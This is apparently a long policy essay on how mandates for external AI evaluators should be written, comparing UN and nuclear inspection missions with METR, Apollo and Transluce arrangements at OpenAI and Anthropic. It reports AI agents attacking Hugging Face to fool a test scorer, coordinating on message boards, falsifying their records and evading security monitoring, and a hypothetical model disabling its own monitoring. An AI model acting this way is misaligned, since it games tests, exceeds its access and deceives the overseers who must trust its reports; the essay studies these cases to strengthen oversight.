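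A mandate can also require the developer to give written reasons before it punishes anyone for talking to an evaluator, and to let someone outside the company review the case. The evaluator could then give evidence to that reviewer in private instead of taking sides in public. A developer could still cite another reason to dismiss someone it disliked. Evaluators should therefore promise staff only the protections the mandate provides, and tell them before an interview who will know it took place.

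### Holding what others want

UNSCOM's experience with American intelligence showed that others can exploit what inspectors see. An AI evaluator's knowledge is valuable to rival developers as well as to governments and thieves. METR's pilot gave it non-public information about four rival companies, so anyone who got into its files could learn about all of them.

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR itself. When a developer gives it access to an unreleased model, METR assigns the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers on that evaluation can see what the model writes, and they use the codename even among themselves. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

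Some of the rules concern leaks that an honest person could easily cause. METR warns its staff about calendar entries that appear on screens outside meeting rooms, and about betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. It also warns them against confirming that they do not have access to something. If a journalist asks which of four developers has a new model, a researcher who truthfully rules out three reveals that it is the fourth. Similarly, METR's staff should avoid saying in conversation that no laboratory can yet do a certain task, since they may have seen one that can.

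METR described these measures in February 2026. The next month, an attacker stole a credential for publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of computing credits over three weeks, according to METR (2026). METR was slow to notice because its ordinary tests already use so much computing, and because the developer had provided the credits for free, so METR received no large bill that could have alerted it to the theft.

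In May attackers probed METR's public systems, perhaps hoping to access frontier models. Around the same time METR accidentally left some unpublished data exposed through one of its public tools. The data included output from non-public models, which should not have been there. An independent security researcher found and reported the problem. METR believes the attackers did not find the exposed data, and that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a head of security and separated its public services from its internal systems.

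METR showed its account to several AI companies before publishing it on 31 August, and made minor changes to the wording. This was reasonable, since some of the data at risk came from such companies. It also shows that developers need to examine their evaluators, who will sometimes be tempted to play down their own accidents. METR seems to have resisted that temptation fairly well by giving the value of the stolen credits and explaining why it had missed the theft.

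Letting fewer outsiders in does not guarantee that a developer will keep its secrets. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in a separate incident. METR has no known loss of sensitive information, but it has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and each new client makes its files more attractive to steal. An evaluator should spend more on security as it holds more secrets, and a mandate can require an outside firm to test the evaluator's defences before it receives any secrets.

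Governments can openly ask evaluators for information. AISI is part of the British government, so a developer that gives AISI a model without safeguards is also giving it to a state. METR is private, but its president gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September about the Hugging Face incident, and a future committee or court could demand more than METR wanted to share. No contract can override such an order, but a mandate can require the evaluator to tell the developer about it where the law allows, and to hand over only what it must. When no law compels disclosure, an evaluator could follow Hans Blix's rule from the Iraq inspections, that information flows only towards the inspectors, and apply it to rival developers as well as governments.

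An evaluator can also reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive records on the developer's own computers and keeping no copies, so that anyone who breaks into the evaluator's systems will not find them. But the evaluator will then have little evidence if the developer later disputes what the records contained. It could keep a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that does not reveal the contents but would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The developer could still delete the file, so the mandate would also have to require the developer to keep it for a set period.

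## What a narrow mandate leaves unseen

An evaluator that keeps no copies of a developer's files gives thieves less to steal, but it also has less to consult when a new question comes up. Many of the safeguards that have served outside bodies well are restrictions of this sort. The general case for restriction rests on four premises:

1. People agree more readily to a short list of tasks than to an open-ended inquiry.
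2. A body that keeps to its list gives them less reason to suspect it of spying or taking sides.
3. A body can finish a short list with the staff, time and money it has.
4. A body that gets in, stays in and finishes its work finds out more than one that its hosts refuse or expel, or that takes on too much.

If all of this is true, the world will usually learn more from a narrow mandate than from a broad one. Syria supports the point about consent, since Assad's government kept receiving the inspectors who could not name culprits. The point about suspicion is shakier, because separatists in Ukraine shot at the OSCE monitors' drones even though the monitors blamed nobody for individual shots.

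The larger problem is that a monitor or auditor that completes its list of checks learns only about the items on it, and the people it examines often help write that list. The argument for a narrow mandate therefore holds only if the trouble lies within limits that everyone agreed on before anyone had looked.

Drafters can narrow a mandate in four ways, by limiting the monitor's function, access, period or question. Suppose a city sends a hygiene inspector to a restaurant with rats in the cellar. Her function is narrow if she may write a report but not close the kitchen. Her access is narrow if she may enter the kitchen but not the cellar. Her period is narrow if she may look only at March and the rats came in April. Her question is narrow if the city has asked her only whether the fridges are cold enough. Anyone repairing a failed mandate has to know which limit caused the failure, because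 giving the inspector the power to close the kitchen, for example, will not help her find the rats.

### Rwanda, 1994

In October 1993 the Security Council sent a mission called UNAMIR to help carry out a peace agreement between Rwanda's Hutu-led government and a mainly Tutsi rebel army. The Council authorised 2,548 troops, who could monitor the cease-fire, investigate breaches and "contribute to the security of the city of Kigali" within an area the parties were to keep free of weapons. It did not give them the general task of protecting civilians.

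On 11 January 1994 the UN force commander in Rwanda, General Roméo Dallaire, cabled UN headquarters in New York about an informant who trained militiamen for the president's party. The informant had orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali, and suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in twenty minutes. He also offered to reveal a weapons cache, which Dallaire planned to seize within 36 hours. Headquarters replied that a raid would exceed the mandate, and told Dallaire to take the information to the president and to the ambassadors of Belgium, France and the United States.

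UNAMIR therefore had warning of what was coming, and its narrow mandate was the stated reason for not acting. But Dallaire thought the mandate's wording on Kigali's security covered the raid. Headquarters, three months after the battle in Mogadishu, read it more cautiously. The mandate also did not stop officials from passing the warning on. A UN inquiry led by Ingvar Carlsson, a former Swedish prime minister, later found that they should have told the whole Security Council about the cable but did not.

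The genocide began on the night of 6 April. Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers the next day, and Belgium withdrew its contingent. On 21 April the Council cut the force to 270. In mid-May it authorised 5,500 troops to protect civilians at risk. This was close to the mandate UNAMIR had lacked in January, but governments supplied troops so slowly that few arrived before the genocide ended in July, with about 800,000 people dead.

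Carlsson's inquiry, which reported in December 1999, attributed the overriding failure to a lack of resources and will. This fits what happened in May 1994, when the Council improved the mandate's wording but almost no troops came. The inquiry also criticised the original mandate. The officers who scouted the mission had estimated that it needed 4,500 troops, but the UN Secretariat recommended fewer because it doubted that the Council would agree to that many. The planners had also overlooked an August 1993 report in which a UN human rights investigator, Waly Bacre Ndiaye, raised the possibility of genocide. They had planned to police a peace agreement without asking whether powerful people meant to wreck it. Planning this narrowly did harm before the mission arrived, because it determined how many soldiers came and what they expected to do.

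### Srebrenica, 1995

The Council promised much more in Bosnia. In April 1993 it declared Srebrenica, a mainly Muslim town besieged by Bosnian Serb forces, a "safe area", free from armed attack. Two months later it told UN troops to deter attacks on Srebrenica and five other safe areas. It authorised them to use force, "acting in self-defence", in reply to bombardments and incursions. UN planners thought deterring attacks by strength would take about 34,000 more troops, but the Council chose a "light option" of 7,600.

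When Bosnian Serb forces attacked on 6 July 1995, fewer than 600 lightly armed Dutch soldiers were in the enclave. They asked for air support several times, but their superiors held it back until 11 July, when two aircraft dropped bombs. The town fell that afternoon. Over the following days the Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys.

Kofi Annan had led the peacekeeping department during both disasters, and as Secretary-General he published the UN's own report on Srebrenica in November 1999. He blamed an attachment to impartiality and non-violence that did not suit the war in Bosnia. He wrote that the safe areas had neither the consent of the parties nor a credible military deterrent. The phrase about self-defence made it easier for commanders to hesitate, but 600 soldiers would not have been a credible deterrent even with better wording.

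Srebrenica supports one premise of the argument for narrowness, because the Council had promised more than the troops could deliver. People stayed in the enclave partly because they believed the promise. The Dutch soldiers were also free to report what they saw, which was a far smaller task. They did not see the mass killing itself, but Annan's report faults them for not fully describing to their superiors the sinister signs they saw after the town fell. Annan thought that prompt and detailed reports might have saved some lives.

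### The inspectors who counted the wrong uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under the standard agreement of the early 1970s, a state declares its material and inspectors count it, mostly at agreed points in declared facilities. They work like stocktakers. For each facility they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

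A result well above measurement error suggests that someone has removed material. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, soon enough for other states to respond. But the method cannot detect material that was never in the accounts. If a secret plant produces 10 kilograms of plutonium, every term in the equation stays the same.

Iraq exploited the narrow mandate of IAEA inspectors. They regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad, and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment for a bomb in other buildings there, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with the right to go anywhere in Iraq uncovered a hidden programme that had employed thousands of people.

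The main limit was the inspectors' access, not their function. Even with the power to arrest scientists or seal reactors, they would still have been counting only declared uranium. On paper, the agreement covered all of a state's nuclear material in peaceful use, declared or not, and let the IAEA ask for special inspections when it lacked information. But the IAEA had never used one to look for an undeclared site. Over time, limited access had also led its staff into the habit of asking whether a state's accounts were correct without asking whether they were complete.

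In May 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved a model Additional Protocol that states can add to their agreements. A state that adopts it also declares its uranium mines, its nuclear waste, research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit any place on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for an inspection. They can ask to see places the state has not listed, and they can take swabs of dust, which can reveal enrichment years after it happened.

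The protocol did not change the inspectors' role. They still verify and report to the board, and governments decide what to do. The protocol also limits how inspectors use the new access. They may not mechanically check everything a state has declared, and the state can cover sensitive equipment as long as inspectors can still answer their question. These limits made wider access easier to accept, and more than 140 states now have a protocol in force.

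The protocol has produced results. In August 2004, six months after it took effect in South Korea, the country disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. But a state has to agree to the protocol, and can stop applying it. Iran did so in February 2021, and the IAEA soon lost track of Iran's production of centrifuge parts.

An auditor of AI developers could widen its access in the same way. It could ask to see training runs the developer has not listed, without gaining a say in whether the developer releases a model.

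### What the statistics measure

Inquiries into disasters cover a biased sample of missions, because nobody commissions an inquiry when a mission prevents a massacre. Political scientists have therefore compared many missions at once. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2013) collected monthly figures on UN troops, police and unarmed observers in African civil wars from 1991 to 2008, and on how many civilians governments and rebels deliberately killed. They then estimated how these deaths varied with the number of each kind of personnel, controlling for other features of the war.

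They found a large effect for troops. With everything else at typical values, their model predicts about 106 civilian deaths a month with no UN troops and fewer than 2 with 8,000. Because the model is multiplicative, each additional thousand troops cuts expected deaths by about 40%. Few missions in the data had as many as 8,000 troops, however, so the lower figure relies on a small part of the sample. Going from no police to 200 cut expected deaths from 96 to 14. More observers were not associated with fewer deaths, and if anything were associated with more. In a 2014 follow-up study of battle deaths, the same researchers again found a benefit from armed troops, with 10,000 of them cutting deaths by more than 70%, but none from observers.

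The UN tends to send missions to harder cases, so higher death tolls where observers are present don't show that observers cause killings. Suppose there are ten wars, five with 100 civilian deaths a month and five with 50. If the UN sends missions to the worse five and they cut deaths there to 60, those wars will still be deadlier than the other five, even though the missions reduced deaths by 40%.

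Researchers have tried several ways around this. Hultman and her colleagues compared deaths in one month with personnel in the month before. Fortna (2008) studied whether wars resumed after a cease-fire. After adjusting for how difficult each case looked, she found that peacekeepers cut the risk of renewed war by more than half. Gilligan and Sergenti (2008) matched wars that had UN missions with similar wars that did not. They also found that missions helped keep the peace after a war, but found no clear effect on how soon an ongoing war ended.

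Carnegie and Mikulaschek (2020) used the fact that African governments take turns on the Security Council on a fixed schedule. While a government has a seat, it can get more peacekeepers sent to wars it cares about, so the rotation changes troop numbers for reasons unrelated to how bad a war is. The extra peacekeepers still saved civilian lives. But Fjelde, Hultman and Nilsson (2019) found that peacekeepers restrained rebels from killing civilians and had less success with governments, perhaps because missions need the government's consent to stay.

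These findings count against limiting monitors to observation if the aim is to stop violence. On average, monitors who can only watch do not seem to protect anyone, though they may do so in a particular village. The data are less informative about mandates, because they record how many people the UN sent and in what role, and larger forces often had more strongly worded mandates. Death counts also cannot show whether the observers' reports were accurate or useful, which is the fair test of a body sent to observe.

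### Too many tasks

If narrow mandates fail, drafters will be tempted to add tasks. By March 2018 the UN mission in South Sudan had 209 tasks, and Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that it could not possibly carry them all out. "Christmas is over," he said, referring to what diplomats call "Christmas-tree mandates", to which every government adds its own task. A UN review panel had criticised such mandates in 2015.

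Blair, Di Salvatore and Smidt (2022) tested the complaint by comparing what the Council told UN missions in Africa to do between 1998 and 2016 with what the missions did. Missions with more fragmented mandates carried out less of them, especially where fighting continued. This is a correlation, and the Council may give the most tasks to the missions with the worst prospects. But it is plausible that fragmentation makes mandates harder to carry out, because every extra task needs staff, coordination and attention.

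This evidence supports limiting the number of tasks in a mandate, but not the places or dates it covers. An inspector with one task and access to every room is not overloaded in the way the South Sudan mission was, though she may run out of time if the building is big enough.

### Seven questions about Hugging Face

In July 2026, three researchers got permission to examine how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was working for METR on contract. METR accepted its usual free computing credits, worth about $400,000, but no payment.

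On 28 July, the day before METR reached agreement with OpenAI, it published its view of what an investigation after such an incident should cover. The table compares that list, as summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with the terms Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked under, as set out in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

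| METR's list of 28 July | Terms of the investigation |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and how their reasoning developed | Included |
| Whether agents deceived people or worked together | Included |
| Whether the incident was part of a wider pattern | Excluded |
| Whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances | Excluded |
| How training produced the behaviour | Excluded |
| Whether the developer's planned fixes would work | Excluded |
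| Ability to run every model involved | No access to the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete records | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them supplied for the last visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, over three visits in less than three weeks |

The agreement listed seven questions, covering the models, the agents' instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test the agents were taking had contributed. OpenAI asked for the question about the test, and it was a good one. The agents had to break into software by a specified route, and an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs had no such route, which gave the agents a reason to cheat. But the question about the test was the only one about causes outside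 the agents' own reasoning. The investigators could say that a flawed test had provoked the agents, but not ask why OpenAI's training had produced agents that responded by attacking another company.

OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said a model first gained administrator access to an internal system on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. These limits are sensible for a study of one attack, but agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The agreed scope was longer, but virtually all the transcripts came from that week.

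### What more access changed

The investigation still overturned the accepted story, which shows that a narrow question with good evidence can correct a serious mistake. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool their test's automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to check how they had got their answers. Most people, including Platformer's author, had believed that the agents wanted to steal the answers, but they could already work those out. About 1,200 agents had used a shared message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Cotra was so struck by what she found that she called the attack a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

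However, the good evidence arrived late. The investigators expected to visit only once and started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more, and by the end of the visit they had about 285 and a full copy of the message board, which they received too late to study properly. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they proposed a wider set of data but offered to proceed without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose to proceed without it and invited them back for a second visit.

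After that visit, they estimated that their transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at roughly 30%. It then used a simple search like the one they had proposed to collect about 1,200 more transcripts, some of which they had already seen. To check the new set, they had AI agents try to trace 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts. The agents found the exact action behind 93, so the set held roughly nine-tenths of the activity, with a sampling error of about five percentage points.

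With this material and two more days, Wijk and colleagues learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. The researchers also substantially rewrote their account of how the agents had organised themselves. If the work had ended on 31 July as planned, they would have missed the falsification and kept their earlier account. A short task can be finished, but finishing it is only useful if the examiner can tell how much evidence is missing.

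By the end, the investigators had run twelve searches for particular kinds of behaviour but had not had time to absorb much of the output from three of them, including one on how agents evaded security monitoring. They did most of the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents whose records it was reading, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have let them use another company's model. Before the work begins, a mandate should specify which tools investigators may use, since that is part of their access.

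The investigators also never queried the main model. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that even its own researchers could not use it. Locking away a model that has just helped to attack a company is prudent, but it meant the investigators could not put the model in a similar situation to see what it would do. Even if OpenAI had allowed them to investigate whether the agents would have caused worse harm, they could hardly have found out without the model.

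### A strong precedent?

Readers who wanted a fuller investigation quickly objected. One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* complained that the team was far too small and asked why nobody outside OpenAI was examining the other times its agents had overrun its systems. Another refused to call the report independent because OpenAI could remove non-public material and decide whether to invite the same people back. Someone replied that OpenAI had let the investigators return for more evidence at least twice when the first batch was inadequate.

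The case against the narrow period grew stronger after the report came out, when other researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. Agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had communicated there for weeks. Senator Blumenthal (2026), a Connecticut Democrat, asked Sam Altman in a letter of 9 September whether METR and Redwood had received the data on this activity. The researchers who found the posts suggested that OpenAI had known of the site by June. If so, the company had reason to think the problem was older and wider than the incident it had asked outsiders to examine.

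In an article covered by Common Dreams, two policy experts, Arnold and Llerena, objected to the arrangement as a whole. As far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in specialists such as METR. The company would then no longer set the period or the questions, but this change would not by itself provide more days or better tools for reading thousands of long transcripts.

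The investigators called the exercise "a strong precedent". OpenAI had brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and answered their questions readily. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders after a serious incident had affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions.

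They are right about the early start and the raw records, which no developer had to provide and which future investigators should ask for, but their critics are right about the dates and the exclusions. In its list of 28 July, METR accepted that a narrow first investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner, and this one did so in four weeks. That justifies a narrow investigation only if somebody then carries out the wider one. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI engaged METR again in November, but for an assessment it described as "less expansive" than METR had proposed. A developer that wants credit for a quick first investigation should agree at the same time who will examine the causes, and by when.

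## Reporting, redaction and the right to say what was not seen

A mandate's reporting clause determines who can read the findings and who can change them beforehand. Even when a monitoring body has good access, whether it serves the public or only those it examines often depends on this clause. If the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had agreed to report only to OpenAI, the company would have had the same findings, but everyone else would still believe that its agents had wanted to steal the answers.

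Suppose an evaluator finds that a model switched off its own monitoring in 12 of 400 test runs, and traces the fault to a secret training method. The reporting clause could take four forms:

- Report to the parties only. The developer reads the report, along with anyone else the mandate names. The public never hears about the 12 runs unless somebody leaks them.
- Publish with approval. The evaluator writes a public report but needs the developer's consent, so the developer can hold out until "12 of 400" becomes "a small number", or refuse altogether.
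- Publish after limited redaction. The developer can strike out the training method, because the mandate lists trade secrets as a ground for removal, but it can't strike out the 12 runs.
- Publish freely. The evaluator decides what to print, and takes the blame if it gives away the training method.

If the evaluator needs the developer's approval to publish, delay favours the developer, because nothing appears until it agrees. If the developer can only redact, the report should come out unless the developer names a permitted ground in time. This works only if the list of grounds is short, because a developer that may remove any "non-public information" can remove nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns, including the 12 runs.

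OpenAI used two of these arrangements at once in 2025. According to its answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), evaluators could publish freely about a model after its release but needed approval to publish results from pre-release testing. OpenAI also had the final say over the content of its system cards, the safety documents it issues with its models. Evaluators were therefore freest to publish when their findings could no longer affect the decision to release the model.

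### Hebron: reports for the parties only

The Temporary International Presence in Hebron (TIPH) shows the benefits and drawbacks of confidential reporting. Hebron is a Palestinian city in the West Bank where Israeli soldiers guard several hundred Israeli settlers living among tens of thousands of Palestinians. In February 1994 a settler shot dead 29 Palestinians at prayer there, and the Security Council called for an international presence. The first mission lasted three months. A longer one began in February 1997, after Israel handed most of the city to the Palestinian Authority but kept control of about a fifth, including the old centre.

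Norway and five other countries supplied the observers, who were unarmed. They patrolled the streets and wrote up incidents, but they had no police powers and could not intervene. They sent their reports to Israel, the Palestinian Authority and the contributing governments, and published none of them. Either side could end the mission by declining to renew its mandate.

In December 2018 the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* published the contents of the mission's confidential report on its first twenty years. The mission had drawn on more than 40,000 incident reports and concluded that Israel was severely and regularly breaching the rights of Hebron's Palestinian residents, and that the city was moving away from what the two sides had agreed in 1997. On 28 January 2019 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that he would not renew the mandate, saying that the mission acted against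 Israel. The mandate lapsed three days later.

The leak was probably not the only reason. Settlers had campaigned against the mission for years. In 2018 one observer had slapped a settler's child, and a camera had apparently caught another puncturing a car tyre. Netanyahu also faced an election in ten weeks. But Israel had received the observers' incident reports for two decades without ending the mission, and it ended it six weeks after other people could read the conclusions. That is at least consistent with the usual defence of confidentiality, that governments will tolerate criticism as long as nobody else hears it.

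Confidentiality helped keep observers on the streets for 22 years, and their presence may have restrained some violence. But by the mission's own account, confidentiality led to little improvement. Israel and the Palestinian Authority both received the reports, but only Israel had the power to change things in the old centre, and the reports mostly criticised its soldiers and settlers. The residents had the strongest reason to use the findings but could not cite them in court or show them to a journalist.

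Secrecy also made the leak harder for the mission to handle. A newspaper chose which passages the public saw, and the observers could hardly explain their methods or correct a misreading without disclosing more of a confidential report. A short public summary every year might have started the dispute sooner, but it would have been about text the observers had written for the public.

### Sinai: why the same rule works better

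The Multinational Force and Observers (MFO) also reports to the parties, and it has lasted much longer. Egypt and Israel created it in 1981 to monitor their peace treaty, because the Soviet Union would have blocked a UN force. It has more than a thousand soldiers and a small unit of civilian observers, who check that both countries keep to the limits on troops and weapons in Sinai and in a narrow strip on the Israeli side of the border. Egypt, Israel and the United States share its running costs.

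The MFO must carry out an inspection within 48 hours if either government asks for one, and it gives its findings to both. If it confirms a violation, the government responsible has another 48 hours to correct it.

Here the state harmed by a violation always reads the report and can respond. If Egypt moves too many tanks into Sinai, Israel learns about it and can complain to Cairo, ask Washington for help or move its own army. Egypt can do the same if Israel breaks the rules. Publishing the report would add little to this pressure, and it might make a violation harder to correct quietly because the violator would have to back down in public.

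Confidential reporting still leaves the public unable to check the parties' claims. In September 2025 Israeli officials complained through the press that Egypt had built up its forces in Sinai beyond the treaty's limits. Egypt replied that it had coordinated its deployments with Israel. The MFO was the obvious body to settle the matter, but outsiders could not read its observers' findings.

Confidential reporting therefore works best when the people a violation would hurt receive the report and can act on it. An AI evaluator that reports only to the developer fails this test more clearly than TIPH did, since the Palestinian Authority at least got a copy. An evaluator could pass without publishing everything if it sent the full report to a regulator or another body that can stop a release.

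### What the companies wanted to control

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But sources told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic appeared to have changed its position by 8 October.

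Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports, but that it redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

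The companies reasonably fear leaks to rivals, and some details should not be published at all. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, advises evaluators to withhold dangerous test material, methods for defeating a model's safeguards, and some test questions that developers could otherwise train on. It suggests different versions of a report for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers. These are reasons to allow limited redaction, but not to let companies approve the conclusions.

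A company can also soften a report without redacting it. METR and Redwood Research disclosed that they had changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after comments from OpenAI. Comments can improve a report, and METR and Redwood were free to reject them. But no list of redaction grounds would cover tone, which is not a trade secret. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. An evaluator can show readers how much the comments mattered by listing the substantive changes it made in response.

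On 14 October METR published its own proposal, which asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about access limits and redactions, Reuters reported. Each request addresses a way a developer could weaken a report without vetoing it. Staff say less if a manager is listening, a finding loses its value if it comes out after the model does, and readers overrate an inspection if they don't know what it missed. In October METR also set out how it would assess the alignment of unreleased models. It wanted access to code and infrastructure, including training code and simulation tools, comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions, according to Mother Jones.

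### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. According to Reuters, it sorts evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The top tier, which includes only METR, has similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

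Six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Infobae reports that enforceable agreements keep the rest of METR's staff, including researchers on its other projects, out of the six's work.

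Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information, but only in narrow categories the two defined beforehand. METR may then describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing the redacted information.

This right to object is the best feature of the agreement because it discourages unnecessary redactions. If Anthropic redacts two paragraphs about a security failure, METR can write that one of them contained nothing sensitive. Readers will not learn what the paragraph said, but they will know that METR disagreed with the redaction, and a journalist or a senator can ask about it. Anthropic still has the final say over what is redacted.

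Narrow redaction categories can also cover a lot of evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative about the company's pace that October, so outsiders can learn what METR thinks more easily than they can check its reasoning.

SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review, so SecureBio's promotion depends on the company whose work it is judging. A probationary period makes sense for an organisation about to handle dangerous information, and nothing suggests that SecureBio has softened its views. But Anthropic could publish the conditions for promotion in advance and limit them to criteria such as competence and security. People would then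 have less reason to suspect that SecureBio had lost its place because of a critical review.

### OpenAI's agreements with Apollo, METR and Transluce

OpenAI announced four assessments in November. Goodfire's is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the terms for the other three are more relevant to public reporting.

Apollo Research has the most detailed public terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. The team will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and the other on the remaining claims.

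OpenAI will provide relevant code and data, records of training runs, and access to versions of models from partway through training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. It may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible or could harm security or its intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

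METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. METR can set its own priorities within the run and search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The two have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

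Transluce takes no payment for its six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce says it controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", a much broader ground than Anthropic's predefined categories. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

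| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Do models covertly subvert their controls, and would anyone notice? | What misbehaviour occurred in the largest reinforcement learning run? | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? |
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | A first phase on one training run | Six weeks |
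| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, without customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, code, training data and monitoring records | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from the run | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Staff | May talk as they would to a colleague, outside the excluded subjects | OpenAI approves who may talk; Apollo can suggest people | OpenAI approves who may talk; METR can ask for others | OpenAI approves who may talk; Transluce can ask for others |
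| What the company may remove | Information in narrow, predefined categories | Confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may say about gaps | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified | The conditions of its work, the effect of redactions, and refused confirmations | Whether OpenAI made major redactions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

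The ban on results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in the table. In September, Apollo Research had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem began much earlier in development. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in an internal model, it can tell the public only what it can show with released models.

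Transluce will, however, give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI has said that this committee can delay a release, so one recipient of the complete findings can act on them. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. This arrangement is closer to the one in Sinai than the one in Hebron, provided the committee members are willing to confront the company's management, though the public will have no way to tell whether they do.

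### What staff say

Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof before it can publish anything an employee tells it. The common protocols OpenAI published for its assessors also have a section on employee discussions and attestation. According to NPR, if someone OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one of the monitors was switched off for two weeks in August. Apollo can publish this if the logs show a two-week gap, or if OpenAI attests that it happened. If the logs fall outside the agreed scope and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say only that OpenAI would not confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

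The rule has some merit, because a formal attestation is hard for the company to disown later. But OpenAI controls both ways of confirming the engineer's account, because it writes the attestations and decides which records Apollo can see. Apollo would have more evidence if a refused attestation automatically entitled it to the relevant records.

### OpenAI's reasons and the pledge it made

OpenAI argued that public reports by independent assessors would give people a clearer view of how laboratories manage risk, and that the access would help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", as ITPro reported. It replied to critics of the limits that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

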